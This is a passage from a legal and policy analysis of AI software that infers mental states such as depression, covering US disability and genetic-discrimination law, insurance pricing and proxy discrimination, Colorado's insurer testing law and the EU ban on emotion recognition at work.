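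The insurer could still profit from the score, but it would overcharge about eight truthful applicants for every applicant with undisclosed depression whose premium it raised. It has fairer ways to deal with concealment, such as asking specific questions about symptoms and time off work. Australian law, for example, already requires applicants to take reasonable care not to misrepresent their health.

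### Cheaper and faster cover

Insurers also argue that bans hurt customers who would benefit from sharing their data. ACLI, the US life insurers' association, said in *Let Floridians Use Their Own Personal Information* that Florida's genetic bill would stop people from using their own information to get a lower rate and would price out some of the state's neediest residents. Munich Re likewise warned that fewer people would qualify for "preferred" rates.

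Other customers pay for those lower rates. In the example, separate prices save 900 low-risk customers $20 each and cost 100 high-risk customers an extra $180 each, so the savings and the added costs both total $18,000. Separate prices have a further benefit if they bring back the 180 low-risk customers who would not pay $120, but some high-risk customers will be unable to afford $300. Insurers may lose little either way. A witness seeking an amendment to Canada's genetic bill told a parliamentary committee that insurers can adjust their premiums to protect their profits, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

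Faster cover would be a more general benefit. An insurer might use a short voice recording instead of a medical examination and approve a policy the same day, saving time for high-risk and low-risk applicants alike. Experience with genetic bans is of little help in judging this benefit. The Australian Treasury expected a total ban to cause no delays, but insurers had not been relying on genetic tests for speed. By insurers' own figures for 2022, applicants disclosed a test in only 1,674 of more than 200,000 underwriting decisions, and the result counted against the applicant in 90.

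No insurer is publicly known to use mental-state scores in underwriting, so customers would probably lose few existing discounts or quick approvals if a ban passed now. A ban could prevent useful products later, especially if the software becomes much more accurate. The Treasury recommended regular reviews of Australia's ban on insurers' use of genetic test results, to catch any adverse selection early. A review of a ban on mental-state scores could also compare applicants' waiting times and premiums with those in places that allow insurers to use the scores.

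## How far disability and mental health law already reaches an inferred state

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) already gives the applicant some protection against an employer who has the score "emotionally unstable". It limits when employers with 15 or more workers may gather medical information and how they may act on a disability. How much it helps depends mainly on whether a court would treat the score as describing an illness or a personality.

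### Before and after the job offer

Employers used to ask about health along with other hiring questions, so rejected applicants could not tell whether the reason was a disability or a bad reference. According to the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), Congress responded by splitting hiring into two stages. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not carry out a medical examination or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, even if it plans to look at the results only later. It also may not ask anyone else a question it could not ask the applicant, so it cannot ask a data vendor whether the applicant is depressed.

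After making a job offer, an employer may require a psychiatric examination unrelated to the job, as long as everyone entering the same job category takes it. A call centre could ask all new recruits for a voice sample and use a model to screen the recordings for depression. It would have to keep the results confidential, and if it withdrew an offer because of a disability, it would have to show that its reason was "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

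GINA is stricter than the ADA because its ban on requesting genetic information continues after a job offer. The Justice Department sued the city of Minneapolis under both laws, alleging that the city's police broke the ADA by refusing to hire a veteran because of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and broke GINA by routinely collecting genetic information during pre-employment examinations.

The ADA's rules tighten again once people start work. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on the ADA and Psychiatric Disabilities* (1997), an employer generally can't require a medical examination without objective evidence that a medical condition will stop an employee from doing essential parts of the job or make the employee dangerous. An employer who scored every worker's calls for depression each week would have no such evidence about most of them, so the scoring would be unlawful if it counts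 as a medical examination.

### When a personality test is a medical examination

In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.*, a federal appeals court considered a similar question about a paper test (Judge Terence Evans, 2005). Three brothers had sued the chain of rental stores where they worked. Employees who wanted promotion had to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire with scales that include depression, paranoia and mania. The company scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations".

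Rent-A-Center argued that it used the MMPI to measure personality and mood, not illness. It suggested that a candidate might score high on the depression scale because he had lost his keys that morning. Evans asked why a company would deny someone a promotion for that. He reasoned that either the test was a very poor guide to who would make a good manager, or it measured more than a passing mood.

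The lower court had sided with the company because no psychologist interpreted the results and the company used a scoring method designed for employment. The appeals court thought the scoring method made little practical difference, because someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and could lose the promotion as a result. The court held that the MMPI was a medical examination because its designers intended it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness, and because using it hurt the prospects of people with a mental disability.

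The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Rent-A-Center chose not to argue that the test was job-related, so the court never considered that defence. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) argued that *Karraker* was correct, but reported that another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had taken a different approach to such tests.

### Whether software that reads voices or emails counts

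The EEOC defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. Its factors include whether a health professional gives or interprets the test, whether the test's purpose is to reveal an impairment, and whether it uses medical equipment. One factor can be enough to make a test a medical examination.

A voice model for depression has a good chance of meeting this definition. Its developers train it to reproduce the results of a clinical questionnaire, and Kintsugi sought clearance for its software as a medical device. An employer who ran Kintsugi's models on interview recordings could argue that no clinician was involved, but Rent-A-Center made the same argument and lost.

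Whether a voice stress test counts as a medical examination is less certain. The EEOC's guidance distinguishes between measuring how well someone performs a task and measuring how their body responds to it. Asking an applicant to carry a thirty-pound box is not a medical examination, but taking their blood pressure afterwards is. An applicant could argue that scoring tremor in a voice is like taking blood pressure. The vendor could reply that polygraphs also measure bodily responses, but the EEOC does not count them as medical examinations because they assess whether people believe what they are saying, not whether they are healthy.

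Software that reads old emails is even harder to describe as an examination, because nobody asks the applicant to do anything. Corada's *What is a "medical examination"?* reproduces the EEOC's definition for current employees, which refers to a test "usually given by a health care professional or in a medical setting". But the word "usually" leaves room for other tests, and the definition still depends on what information the procedure seeks. An employer who uses a language model to look for signs of depression in someone's emails is seeking information about a mental impairment. If courts required the person's participation, employers could avoid the rule by examining people without telling them.

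The EEOC took a similarly broad view in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), which stated that an employer would break the rule by using a tool before a job offer if the tool "could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions." Read literally, that would cover any general-purpose chatbot, whatever the employer asked it.

The agency took this document off its website in January 2025. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found it still missing in March 2026. The document was never binding, and removing it did not change the ADA, but employers and applicants lost the clearest official account of how the examination rule applies to AI.

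Courts have not yet settled how far disability law reaches a mental state inferred by software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a job applicant with anxiety and depression sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs later alleged that Workday's assessments and personality tests could reveal conditions such as anxiety or depression. In March 2026 the judge dismissed the ADA claim of another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive reported that the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how the software would detect her disability.

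She added allegations that such software can detect signs like medical leave and reject people because of "inferred health status". The judge let the amended claim proceed in June 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. But the judge decided only that the new allegations were within the permission to amend the complaint, not that inferring someone's health in this way is illegal.

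Two rulings under a Massachusetts ban on lie detectors in hiring show how much can depend on an employer's stated purpose. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Scores Dismissal of Job Seeker's AI Lie Detector Claims* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed one case because the applicant had not adequately alleged that the bank used its AI tool to detect lies. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that another judge allowed a similar claim against Amazon, which had said it used its assessment to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism. If courts applied the ADA's examination rule in the same way, employers would have a reason not to disclose why they wanted a score. They would gain less from withholding their purpose under *Karraker*, because the court also looked at the test's design and effects.

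### When an employer only thinks someone is ill

The ADA protects people who have a disability, people with a record of one, and people whom an employer regards as having one. Since Congress amended the Act in 2008, someone relying on the third, "regarded as" category has had to show only that the employer acted because of an actual or perceived impairment. The employer has a defence if the impairment is both minor and likely to last six months or less.

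If software labels an applicant "moderately depressed" and the employer rejects the applicant for that reason, the applicant can sue under the ADA whether or not the label is correct. The ADA therefore helps to fill the gap left by GINA, which does not cover manifested conditions.

The "regarded as" limb depends on what the employer believed. If a manager sees only a score of 41 out of 100 next to the word "reject", the manager may never have thought of the applicant as ill. The applicant would then have to persuade a court that the employer is responsible for what its software inferred. The examination rule is more useful in such a case, because an employer can break it without forming any belief about the applicant.

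Hoffman argues that the wording covers impairments that employers think a person has or had, but not ones they expect the person to develop. An employer could reject an applicant because software predicted depression within two years, and argue that it regarded the applicant as healthy. Hoffman has proposed an amendment to close this gap.

Brief distress may also fall outside the Act. The EEOC gave the example of an employee who was agitated at work for about a month around the end of a relationship. A counsellor diagnosed adjustment disorder, but the agency did not consider the condition a disability because it was short and had no lasting effects. An employer that dismissed a worker today after software detected such distress would probably argue that the impairment was minor and temporary.

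### What insurers may do with the score

The ADA restricts insurers much less than employers. Its safe harbour lets insurers underwrite, classify and administer risks in ways that are "based on or not inconsistent with State law", unless they do so as a "subterfuge" to evade the Act's purposes. Federal agencies have argued that insurers need sound actuarial grounds or relevant experience for such decisions, but several appeals courts have not required them to produce data. A disability insurer that charged the applicant more because of the score would therefore have a strong defence in most states.

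The safe harbour protects insurers only when their underwriting is consistent with state law. If a state banned mental-state scores in underwriting, the safe harbour would no longer protect an insurer that used one. States can therefore narrow the federal exemption without an act of Congress.

The Affordable Care Act stops health insurers in the individual and small-employer markets from basing premiums on health. They may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and the number of family members covered. A label like "irritable" is not on the list, so they cannot use it to set premiums, and nobody has to decide whether it describes an illness or whether the software is accurate. A list of permitted factors is therefore much harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones, but applying one to life and disability insurers would be a drastic change because they rely on many more facts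 about each customer.

Mental health parity law, by contrast, has little to do with underwriting. The federal parity act of 2008 requires health plans that cover mental health care to cover it on terms no more restrictive than those for other medical care. For example, a plan that charges patients $30 for most medical visits generally may not charge $60 for therapy. The act doesn't require plans to cover mental health care, although the Affordable Care Act requires it in the individual and small-employer markets. Parity could matter if a health insurer used mood scores to decide whose therapy to approve, because the insurer would have to apply comparable standards to physical treatment. The parity act does not stop a life or disability insurer from buying the scores.

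The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also does not stop disability insurers from paying less for mental illness than for physical illness. Many group policies in the United States pay benefits until retirement age if a physical illness prevents someone from working, but only for up to 24 months if the illness is mental. In *Parker v. Metropolitan Life* (1997), a woman with severe depression challenged such a limit after her benefits stopped. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the ADA did not forbid it.

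These limits reduce what an insurer could save by screening out people with depression, because their claims cost less. But the limits also give the insurer a reason to score the mental state of people who are already claiming. Suppose a policy pays $3,000 a month and a 45-year-old can no longer work because of back pain. If the insurer accepts that the cause is physical, it may have to pay until the claimant is 65, which would total $720,000. If it uses a voice score to argue that the real cause is depression, it may owe only $72,000. A law that banned mental-state scores only in underwriting would not prevent this.

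### What Australian insurers had to prove

Australia's Disability Discrimination Act also lets insurers treat people differently because of a disability if they can justify it. An insurer must base the decision on actuarial or statistical data it can reasonably rely on, and the decision must be reasonable given the data and other relevant factors. If no such data are available and the insurer cannot reasonably obtain any, it may rely on the other factors alone. The state of Victoria has a similar rule.

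Ella Ingram, a Victorian school student, tested that rule. In 2011 she booked a school trip to New York and bought travel insurance from QBE. She had no history of mental illness, but early the next year she developed depression and cancelled the trip on medical advice. QBE refused to pay because its policy excluded all claims caused by mental illness. In *Ingram v QBE* (2015), a Victorian tribunal found that QBE had discriminated against her. QBE had not shown that it based the exclusion on adequate data when it wrote the policy. The tribunal awarded Ingram about A$4,300 for the cost of the trip and A$15,000 for distress.

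Victoria's equal opportunity commission then investigated three other travel insurers, Allianz, Suncorp and World Nomads. In 2019 it concluded that they had also broken the law by selling more than 365,000 policies with blanket mental illness exclusions over eight months. The insurers' actuarial and statistical data did not justify excluding everyone with a mental health condition, because those conditions differ greatly in severity and in how likely they are to disrupt a trip.

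An insurer might present AI scores as an improvement because it could cover most customers and exclude only those the software flagged. It would still need data linking the scores to claims, which a vendor's accuracy figures from testing against a questionnaire would not provide. If the scores did predict claims, the insurer could probably meet the Australian rule's data requirement, even if most of the people flagged were not ill. The rule therefore protects customers more from unsupported assumptions about mental illness than from accurate predictions.

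Australia's definition of disability is broader than the American one in that it includes a disability that someone may have in future or that others attribute to them, so it would cover a prediction of depression. But the predicted or attributed condition must still be a disability, and a reputation for irritability does not qualify.

### Irritable, low or disengaged

Existing law is weakest when the software reports a trait or mood that does not amount to a diagnosis. The EEOC treats stress, irritability and poor judgment as traits that may be linked to an impairment but are not themselves impairments. In an informal letter, EEOC staff (2001) approved of a psychologist who tested police applicants for "emotional suitability" before a job offer and for depression or anxiety afterwards. Under that approach, an employer may screen applicants for irritability before making an offer but must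 wait until afterwards to screen them for depression.

For an applicant scored before a job offer, the ADA works roughly as follows, assuming that courts treat software that reports a diagnosis as a medical examination:

| What the software reports | Applicant has depression | Applicant has no disorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Moderately depressed" | Examination ban; ban on disability discrimination | Examination ban; "regarded as" limb |
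| "Irritable" or "disengaged" | Possible claim that the score screens out disabled people | No clear protection |

The possible claim in the lower row comes from a rule against selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities. The EEOC gave the example of a personality test that asks whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic". The question is lawful in itself. But the employer may have broken the law if an applicant with major depression who could do the work answers "no" and loses the job as a result. An applicant who had told no one about their depression would have to disclose it in court to bring this claim.

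Applicants may also get less help from the government with such claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that an executive order directs the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, and that this makes it harder for the agency to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally.

An automated personality test marked Kyle Behm, an American university student with a diagnosed mental health condition, as a poor candidate for a minimum-wage job. He found out only because a friend worked for the employer. His father, a lawyer, argued that the test amounted to an unlawful medical examination. In 2017 the retailer Lowe's announced changes to its online applications so that it could more easily consider people with mental health disabilities.

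Software that labels an applicant "emotionally unstable" might or might not count as a medical examination, depending on how its model was trained. A vendor might train the model on a depression questionnaire and call the result "instability". Under *Karraker*, the applicant could argue that the software's clinical origin matters more than the label. But if the vendor trained the model to measure neuroticism, the employer could say that it was testing temperament. People prone to low mood would score badly on both models, but only the first would clearly resemble a medical examination.

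Employers who know about a diagnosis can also attribute a rejection to character. CPR News' *Arapahoe County sheriff force faces EEOC probe over employee screening practices* describes a woman who lost an offer of a civilian communications job at a Colorado sheriff's office after she told a psychologist at the screening company Psychological Dimensions that she had experienced anxiety and post-traumatic stress years earlier. The county blamed her "lack of candor" and said she had played down her past problems. The EEOC has accused the sheriff's office of refusing to hire people because of perceived disabilities.

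The county did not know what questions the company asked. The EEOC (2026) went to court in May for information about the company's assessments, but a judge refused the request in June. *When Pre-Employment Assessments Trigger EEOC Scrutiny* (Pryor and Alfheim) explains that the agency had asked about questions used before the job offer, while the woman's complaint was about the interview after it. The investigation continues. An employer that bought a "candour" score from a software vendor could offer the same defence as the county, and might know just as little about what the score measured.

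## How permitted data stand in for forbidden data

An insurer barred from buying or generating mood scores can still charge people with depression more, even unintentionally. Suppose it trains a model on past customers' phone-use logs and claims costs to predict what a customer will cost. The model outputs only a dollar amount, and nobody labels customers "depressed", so a ban on mental-state attributions may not apply. But if people with depression cost more and use their phones differently, many of them will pay higher premiums.

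Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call this proxy discrimination. They argue that AI makes it almost inevitable when the law bars firms from using a fact that helps predict what they want to know and no permitted data measure the same thing more directly.

### How it differs from disparate impact

Proxy discrimination is one kind of disparate impact, in which a practice is useful to the firm partly because it sorts people by the forbidden trait. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. Members are more likely than other people to have relatives with BRCA-linked cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. The insurer is using membership as a proxy for genes, since membership would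 probably stop predicting claims if the model included each person's genetic risk.

The higher price also falls mainly on African Americans, but membership is probably not a proxy for race. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race, provided that facts such as income explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

The same test applies to hiring. Suppose an employer's software rejects applicants who pause for a long time before answering, and people with depression do this more often. If the job is live interpreting, applicants who pause may do it badly whether or not they are depressed, in which case the rule has only a disparate impact. But if pauses predict missed shifts only because people with depression both pause more and miss more shifts, the employer is using pauses as a proxy for depression.

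Firms used to choose their proxies deliberately. In the mid-twentieth century, after legislators barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of these firms refused to serve mostly African American neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Redlining was disparate treatment, which almost every anti-discrimination law forbids. But an insurer that trains a model to predict claims may not know that it is using a proxy.

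### Why training produces substitutes

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match past outcomes, regardless of why an input is useful. If an insurer removes genetic test results from the data, the model will give more weight to inputs that carry some of the same information, such as family history. If the insurer removes that too, the model may rely on visits to a support group's website, or on television viewing and spending. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that a combination of location, browsing and shopping data might identify people with harmful BRCA variants, though none of these is obviously genetic information. GINA's ban on using family history therefore stops a manager from using an obvious substitute for test results, but does much less to stop a model trained on thousands of inputs from using less obvious ones.

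Better data can sometimes reduce the problem. Sex helps predict car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. If an insurer can measure sudden braking directly, proxies for sex add less to its model's predictions. No such replacement exists for the Huntington's gene, because the gene itself causes the disease.

Depression falls between these cases. An employer worried about missed shifts could use attendance records from previous jobs, and a proxy for depression would then add less to its predictions. A disability insurer has no equivalent, because depression can itself stop a person from working.

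### The price that a blind model produces

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, set out the mathematics. Let Y be a customer's claims, X the data that the insurer may use, and M the forbidden fact, here whether the customer has depression. An insurer that used both X and M would charge E[Y | X, M], the average claims of people with the same X and M. An insurer that leaves M out charges

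E[Y | X] = Σₘ E[Y | X, m] × P(m | X).

The sum runs over the possible values of M, here "depressed" and "not depressed". The blind price is thus an average of what the insurer would charge a customer with depression and one without, weighted by P(m | X), the probability of each state given the permitted data. That probability affects the price even though the insurer never calculates it.

Take the 1,000 customers from the adverse selection example, and suppose that the 100 who cost $300 each have depression and the 900 who cost $100 each do not. Sixty of the 100 people with depression use their phones late at night, and so do 90 of the other 900. The habit has no effect of its own on claims. Of the 150 late-night users, 60 (40 per cent) are depressed, so the blind price for all of them is

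0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $100 = $180.

Among the 850 other customers, 40 (4.7 per cent) are depressed, and the blind price is about $109.

More data make the proxy stronger. Suppose the insurer also learns who orders food after midnight, and this habit is as common in each group as late-night phone use but otherwise unrelated to it. Of the 45 customers who do both, 36 are depressed, so the blind price for them is $260. With data on enough such habits, the insurer could charge nearly what it would charge if it knew who was depressed.

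### Taking the forbidden fact out of the price

To correct the price, Lindholm and colleagues replace P(m | X) with a weight P*(m) that is the same for everyone:

corrected price = Σₘ E[Y | X, m] × P*(m).

The usual choice for P*(m) is the share of all customers in each state. Here 10 per cent have depression, so every customer pays 0.1 × $300 + 0.9 × $100 = $120, regardless of how they use their phones at night. This is the pooled price from the earlier example, so it still covers the claims.

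| Customers | Number | Average claims | Blind price | Corrected price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed, late-night phone use | 60 | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| Depressed, no late-night phone use | 40 | $300 | $109 | $120 |
| Not depressed, late-night phone use | 90 | $100 | $180 | $120 |
| Not depressed, no late-night phone use | 810 | $100 | $109 | $120 |

The correction also helps people without depression who share a habit with those who have it. Under the blind price, the 90 people in the third row pay $80 more than they cost.

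If late-night phone use itself raises claims, the corrected price still includes that effect. Suppose it makes people tired and accident-prone, adding $50 to anyone's claims. The blind price for late-night users rises to $230, but the corrected price is $170, compared with $120 for everyone else. People with depression are more likely to be up late, so they pay $150 on average, while people without depression pay $125. That $25 gap is a disparate impact without proxy discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues say their definition does not address disparate impact, so a "discrimination-free" price offers less protection than the term suggests.

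*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that the blind and corrected prices are the same if the forbidden fact adds nothing to what the permitted data already predict. That would be true if late-night phone use accounted for all the extra claims, so that depressed users cost no more than other users with the same phone use. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) likewise finds no indirect discrimination in an example where knowing the protected fact would not change the price.

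The weights may also need adjusting so that premiums cover claims. If late-night phone use added $100 to the claims of people with depression and nothing to anyone else's, premiums based on a weight of 10 per cent would total $121,500, while claims would total $126,000. Raising the weight to about 12.1 per cent would make the two equal, and Lindholm and colleagues allow such adjustments.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a different definition of a fair price, using a formula that makes the price less sensitive to the protected fact. In its example, men are the riskier group, and customers with the riskiest behaviour pay more than the insurer would charge if it knew they were men. A law that required only "non-discriminatory" prices would let insurers choose the formula that suited them.

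### The correction needs data that the law forbids

To calculate the corrected price, the insurer must know which of its past customers were depressed, so that it can compare what people with and without depression cost. An auditor checking whether phone use is a proxy for depression needs the same information. A ban on acquiring that information, meant to protect people's privacy, would stop both from getting it and so make it harder to discover whether insurers are obeying the ban on use.

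Race poses a similar problem, but auditors can estimate a person's race from their surname and address. The nearest equivalent for depression is software that infers it from other data, which the ban is meant to restrict.

Insurers could collect less protected data by using a neural network designed by Lindholm and colleagues, which needs the protected fact for only some customers. The network uses the permitted data to calculate a price for each possible value of the protected fact, and the insurer then averages these prices using fixed weights. In tests on artificial data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the protected facts were complete. When many were missing, it did much better than a network trained only on the customers whose protected facts were known.

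However, the network also learns to predict the protected fact for customers who have not disclosed it. If that fact were depression, the insurer would, to avoid discriminating against these customers, be inferring whether each of them is depressed. A ban on generating scores would need an exception for this that bars the insurer from storing the predictions or using them for anything else.

Insurers could also collect scrambled answers. For example, each customer could toss a coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads, and say "yes, I have depression" if it lands tails. If 10 per cent of customers have depression, about 55 per cent will say yes, and the insurer can calculate the 10 per cent figure without knowing whose answer was true. This protects individuals, but the insurer is still asking about depression, so this method would also need an exception.

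Customers may not answer honestly, particularly if they distrust the insurer. Suppose half the people with depression deny it, whether or not they use their phones late at night. The insurer would treat those 50 people as healthy, and its "corrected" prices would be about $158 for late-night users and $115 for everyone else, instead of $120 for all. An auditor working from the same answers could conclude that the insurer had removed the proxy, even though more than half of the price difference remained.

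Prince and Schwarcz also warn that an insurer that measures how well depression predicts claims will learn how much it could gain by discriminating on purpose. It would be safer for a regulator or an independent auditor to hold the mental health data and give the insurer only the corrected prices.

Employers face tighter limits than insurers because the ADA generally bars them from asking applicants about depression before a job offer. A vendor could test its hiring software without asking applicants by paying volunteers to complete a depression questionnaire and a mock interview, then checking whether the software rejects the depressed volunteers more often. But volunteers with nothing at stake may speak differently from people who need the job, so the employer would still have to assume that the results apply to real applicants.

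Publishing the data is another option. US mortgage lenders must report each applicant's race, sex and income and the outcome of the application, and researchers have used these records to expose redlining. Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge that publication is harder when the protected fact is private, as genetic information is. Depression is also private, so it presents the same difficulty.

### Disparate impact and the missing commission

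Because GINA excludes disparate impact claims, workers have no remedy when an employer unintentionally uses a proxy for their genes. But Section 208, which contains the exclusion, also ordered that a Genetic Nondiscrimination Study Commission be created in May 2014, six years after the Act became law, to review the science and advise Congress on whether to allow such claims.

Five years after that date, *Disparate Impacts and GINA* (Wagner, 2019) found no sign that Congress had appointed any members or that the work had begun. A legislature that copied section 208 into a mental-state law would be copying a rule that Congress had promised to reconsider. If the legislature wanted to postpone the decision, it could set the exclusion to expire on a fixed date, so that inaction would not make the exclusion permanent.

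State insurance law generally does not allow disparate impact claims. Even if it did, Prince and Schwarcz doubt that such claims would do much to limit the use of AI proxies. A firm can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it serves a business necessity, and a proxy is useful because it predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need, but Prince and Schwarcz see no obvious way to find one.

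They may be too pessimistic, because a claimant could propose a corrected version of the firm's own model. The firm would reply, correctly, that the corrected model predicts less well, since the correction deliberately removes some predictive value. In the phone-use example, it removes all the predictive value of the habit. The claim would then depend on how much accuracy the law requires the firm to give up, which a legislature could specify in the statute.

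A rejected applicant would also need evidence that the software harms people with depression as a group, and neither the applicant nor the employer is likely to have it. The same problem makes it hard to use the ADA's rule against criteria that screen out people with disabilities, and federal officials have also become less willing to enforce that rule.

### Colorado's attempt to make insurers test

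Colorado has tried to solve this problem by making insurers do the testing. *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, bans insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Outside data include social media habits, purchases and location. The law covers marketing and claims handling as well as underwriting and pricing, so it could apply to an insurer that used mood data to dispute a disability claim.

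At one stage, legislators took disability out of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB21-169 Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The Colorado Cross Disability Coalition asked them in testimony to restore it, and the final Act protects people with disabilities.

Under the Act, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data or a model that correlates with a protected trait and this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. An insurer that charged late-night phone users $180 could argue that the price matches their average cost and so does not exceed that correlation. It could not argue this if it charged them $250. On that reading, the Act forbids prices that are not justified by claims, but allows a proxy that predicts claims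 accurately. The state's insurance regulator could interpret "reasonable" more strictly.

An exemption could also matter a great deal for mood scores. Life and disability insurers do not have to test "behavioral information" about an individual if it has a direct actuarial relationship to illness or death, unless they are testing it as part of a model that also uses outside data. A phone-use log from a data broker would probably count as outside data. But an insurer that scored its own recorded interviews could argue that the scores were behavioural information and that it had used no outside data.

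The Act handles the conflict over data cautiously. It does not require insurers to ask customers about disability or any other protected trait, and insurers must test only "to the extent practicable". The information they give the regulator is confidential, and a customer who sues cannot use it as evidence.

The Colorado General Assembly left the details to the Colorado Division of Insurance, which has written rules about how insurers manage their models but not about how to test them. The management rules took effect for life insurers in November 2023, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended them to car and health insurers from October 2025. The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to have a system for finding and correcting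 unfair discrimination "with respect to race". It does not require them to look for discrimination against people with disabilities, even though the Act forbids it.

The Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a testing rule for life insurance underwriting in September 2023 (Locke Lord, *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination*, 2023). The life insurers' association responded with its own draft in June 2024 (Willkie, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025), but neither draft became a rule. When life insurers asked what their annual reports should include about testing, the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* acknowledged that no testing rules yet existed. The Division reissued its guidance in June 2026, and ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* says that life, car and health insurers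 still do not have to describe any testing.

It is therefore hard to tell whether the Act has changed what anyone pays. Legislators required the Division to report each year on any resulting changes in insurance rates, but that duty expired in July 2025, before insurers had to report any tests.

### What other regulators ask for

Colorado is still stricter than most states. Actuarial Review describes Colorado's rules as more prescriptive than the 2023 model bulletin on AI from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Many states have adopted the NAIC's approach of setting out general principles.

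An older NAIC handbook tells insurance examiners to look for any factor that is an "obvious proxy" for a prohibited characteristic. If they find one, they should ask whether it is demonstrably related to the risk of loss. Prince and Schwarcz regard this kind of scrutiny as useful against deliberate discrimination but not against AI. Late-night phone use could pass both tests, because few examiners would recognise it as a sign of depression and it predicts claims.

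Connecticut may go further than a single check. In December 2026 it proposed that insurers test AI continually in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Continual testing would work better for inferred moods, because the link between a habit and a mental state can change. But tests could reveal proxies for depression only if someone had data on which customers were depressed.

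Prince and Schwarcz also suggest requiring firms to convince a regulator that each factor has a causal connection to the outcome. This would rule out some strange correlations, but plausible explanations are easy to invent. An insurer could say that late-night phone use causes tiredness and tiredness causes accidents. To check this, the regulator would again need data on depression, to see whether late-night users without depression also claim more.

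### Lists of approved factors

A legislature can avoid the need for such data by listing the factors that insurers may use and forbidding the rest. The Affordable Care Act does this for health premiums, and California's Proposition 103 does it for car insurance. Under Proposition 103, insurers may use a person's driving record, mileage and years of driving experience, plus any factors that the state's insurance commissioner approves as substantially related to the risk of loss. The commissioner has added vehicle type, driver training and marital status.

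A short list of permitted data works by making X a poor guide to M. Suppose an insurer may use only a customer's age group, and depression rates range from 8 to 12 per cent across the groups. The blind prices would range only from $116 to $124. This approach doesn't require anyone to find out who is depressed or which habits are proxies for depression.

There is evidence that health insurers look for other ways to avoid expensive customers. Prince and Schwarcz describe insurers designing benefits that would not appeal to high-risk people and aiming their marketing at healthier ones. One insurer used a square-dancing event to attract healthy older customers. The Affordable Care Act forbids marketing that discourages people with significant health needs from enrolling, but some short-term plans are exempt from its rules. Some insurers' costs rose faster than their revenue, which pushed up premiums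 for everyone.

Proposition 103 has caused less controversy. But both laws apply to insurance that was mandatory, or that legislators intended to be, so low-risk customers could not easily leave when prices stopped reflecting their risk. Life and disability insurance are usually voluntary. Limiting those insurers to a few factors would also stop them from asking about diagnosed illness, which would encourage adverse selection. Prince and Schwarcz consider lists of approved factors one of the most effective answers to proxy discrimination, but perhaps the least likely to work in practice because adopting them would change so much.

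## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's approach is more direct than a list of approved factors. Article 5(1)(f) of its 2024 AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. It applies to the software that produces the inference, so a regulator does not have to prove that a manager relied on a score.

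The article is a single sentence and defines neither "emotions" nor "workplace". The main guide to its scope is the *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the European Commission approved two days after the ban took effect. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes these guidelines as non-binding. National courts may read the article differently, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning.

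### Selling and using the software

The article covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it, so it binds vendors as well as employers. It also covers a case that GINA's wording would miss. An employer that runs a free voice model on its own interview recordings is using an AI system, even if no manager looks at the result.

The article does not separately ban acting on an emotion score. Suppose a retailer's software lawfully infers from a customer's calls that they are often angry, and the retailer sells that information to an employer. The employer could argue that it had used a score but not an AI system. A law modeled on GINA would cover both buying the information and basing a decision on it.

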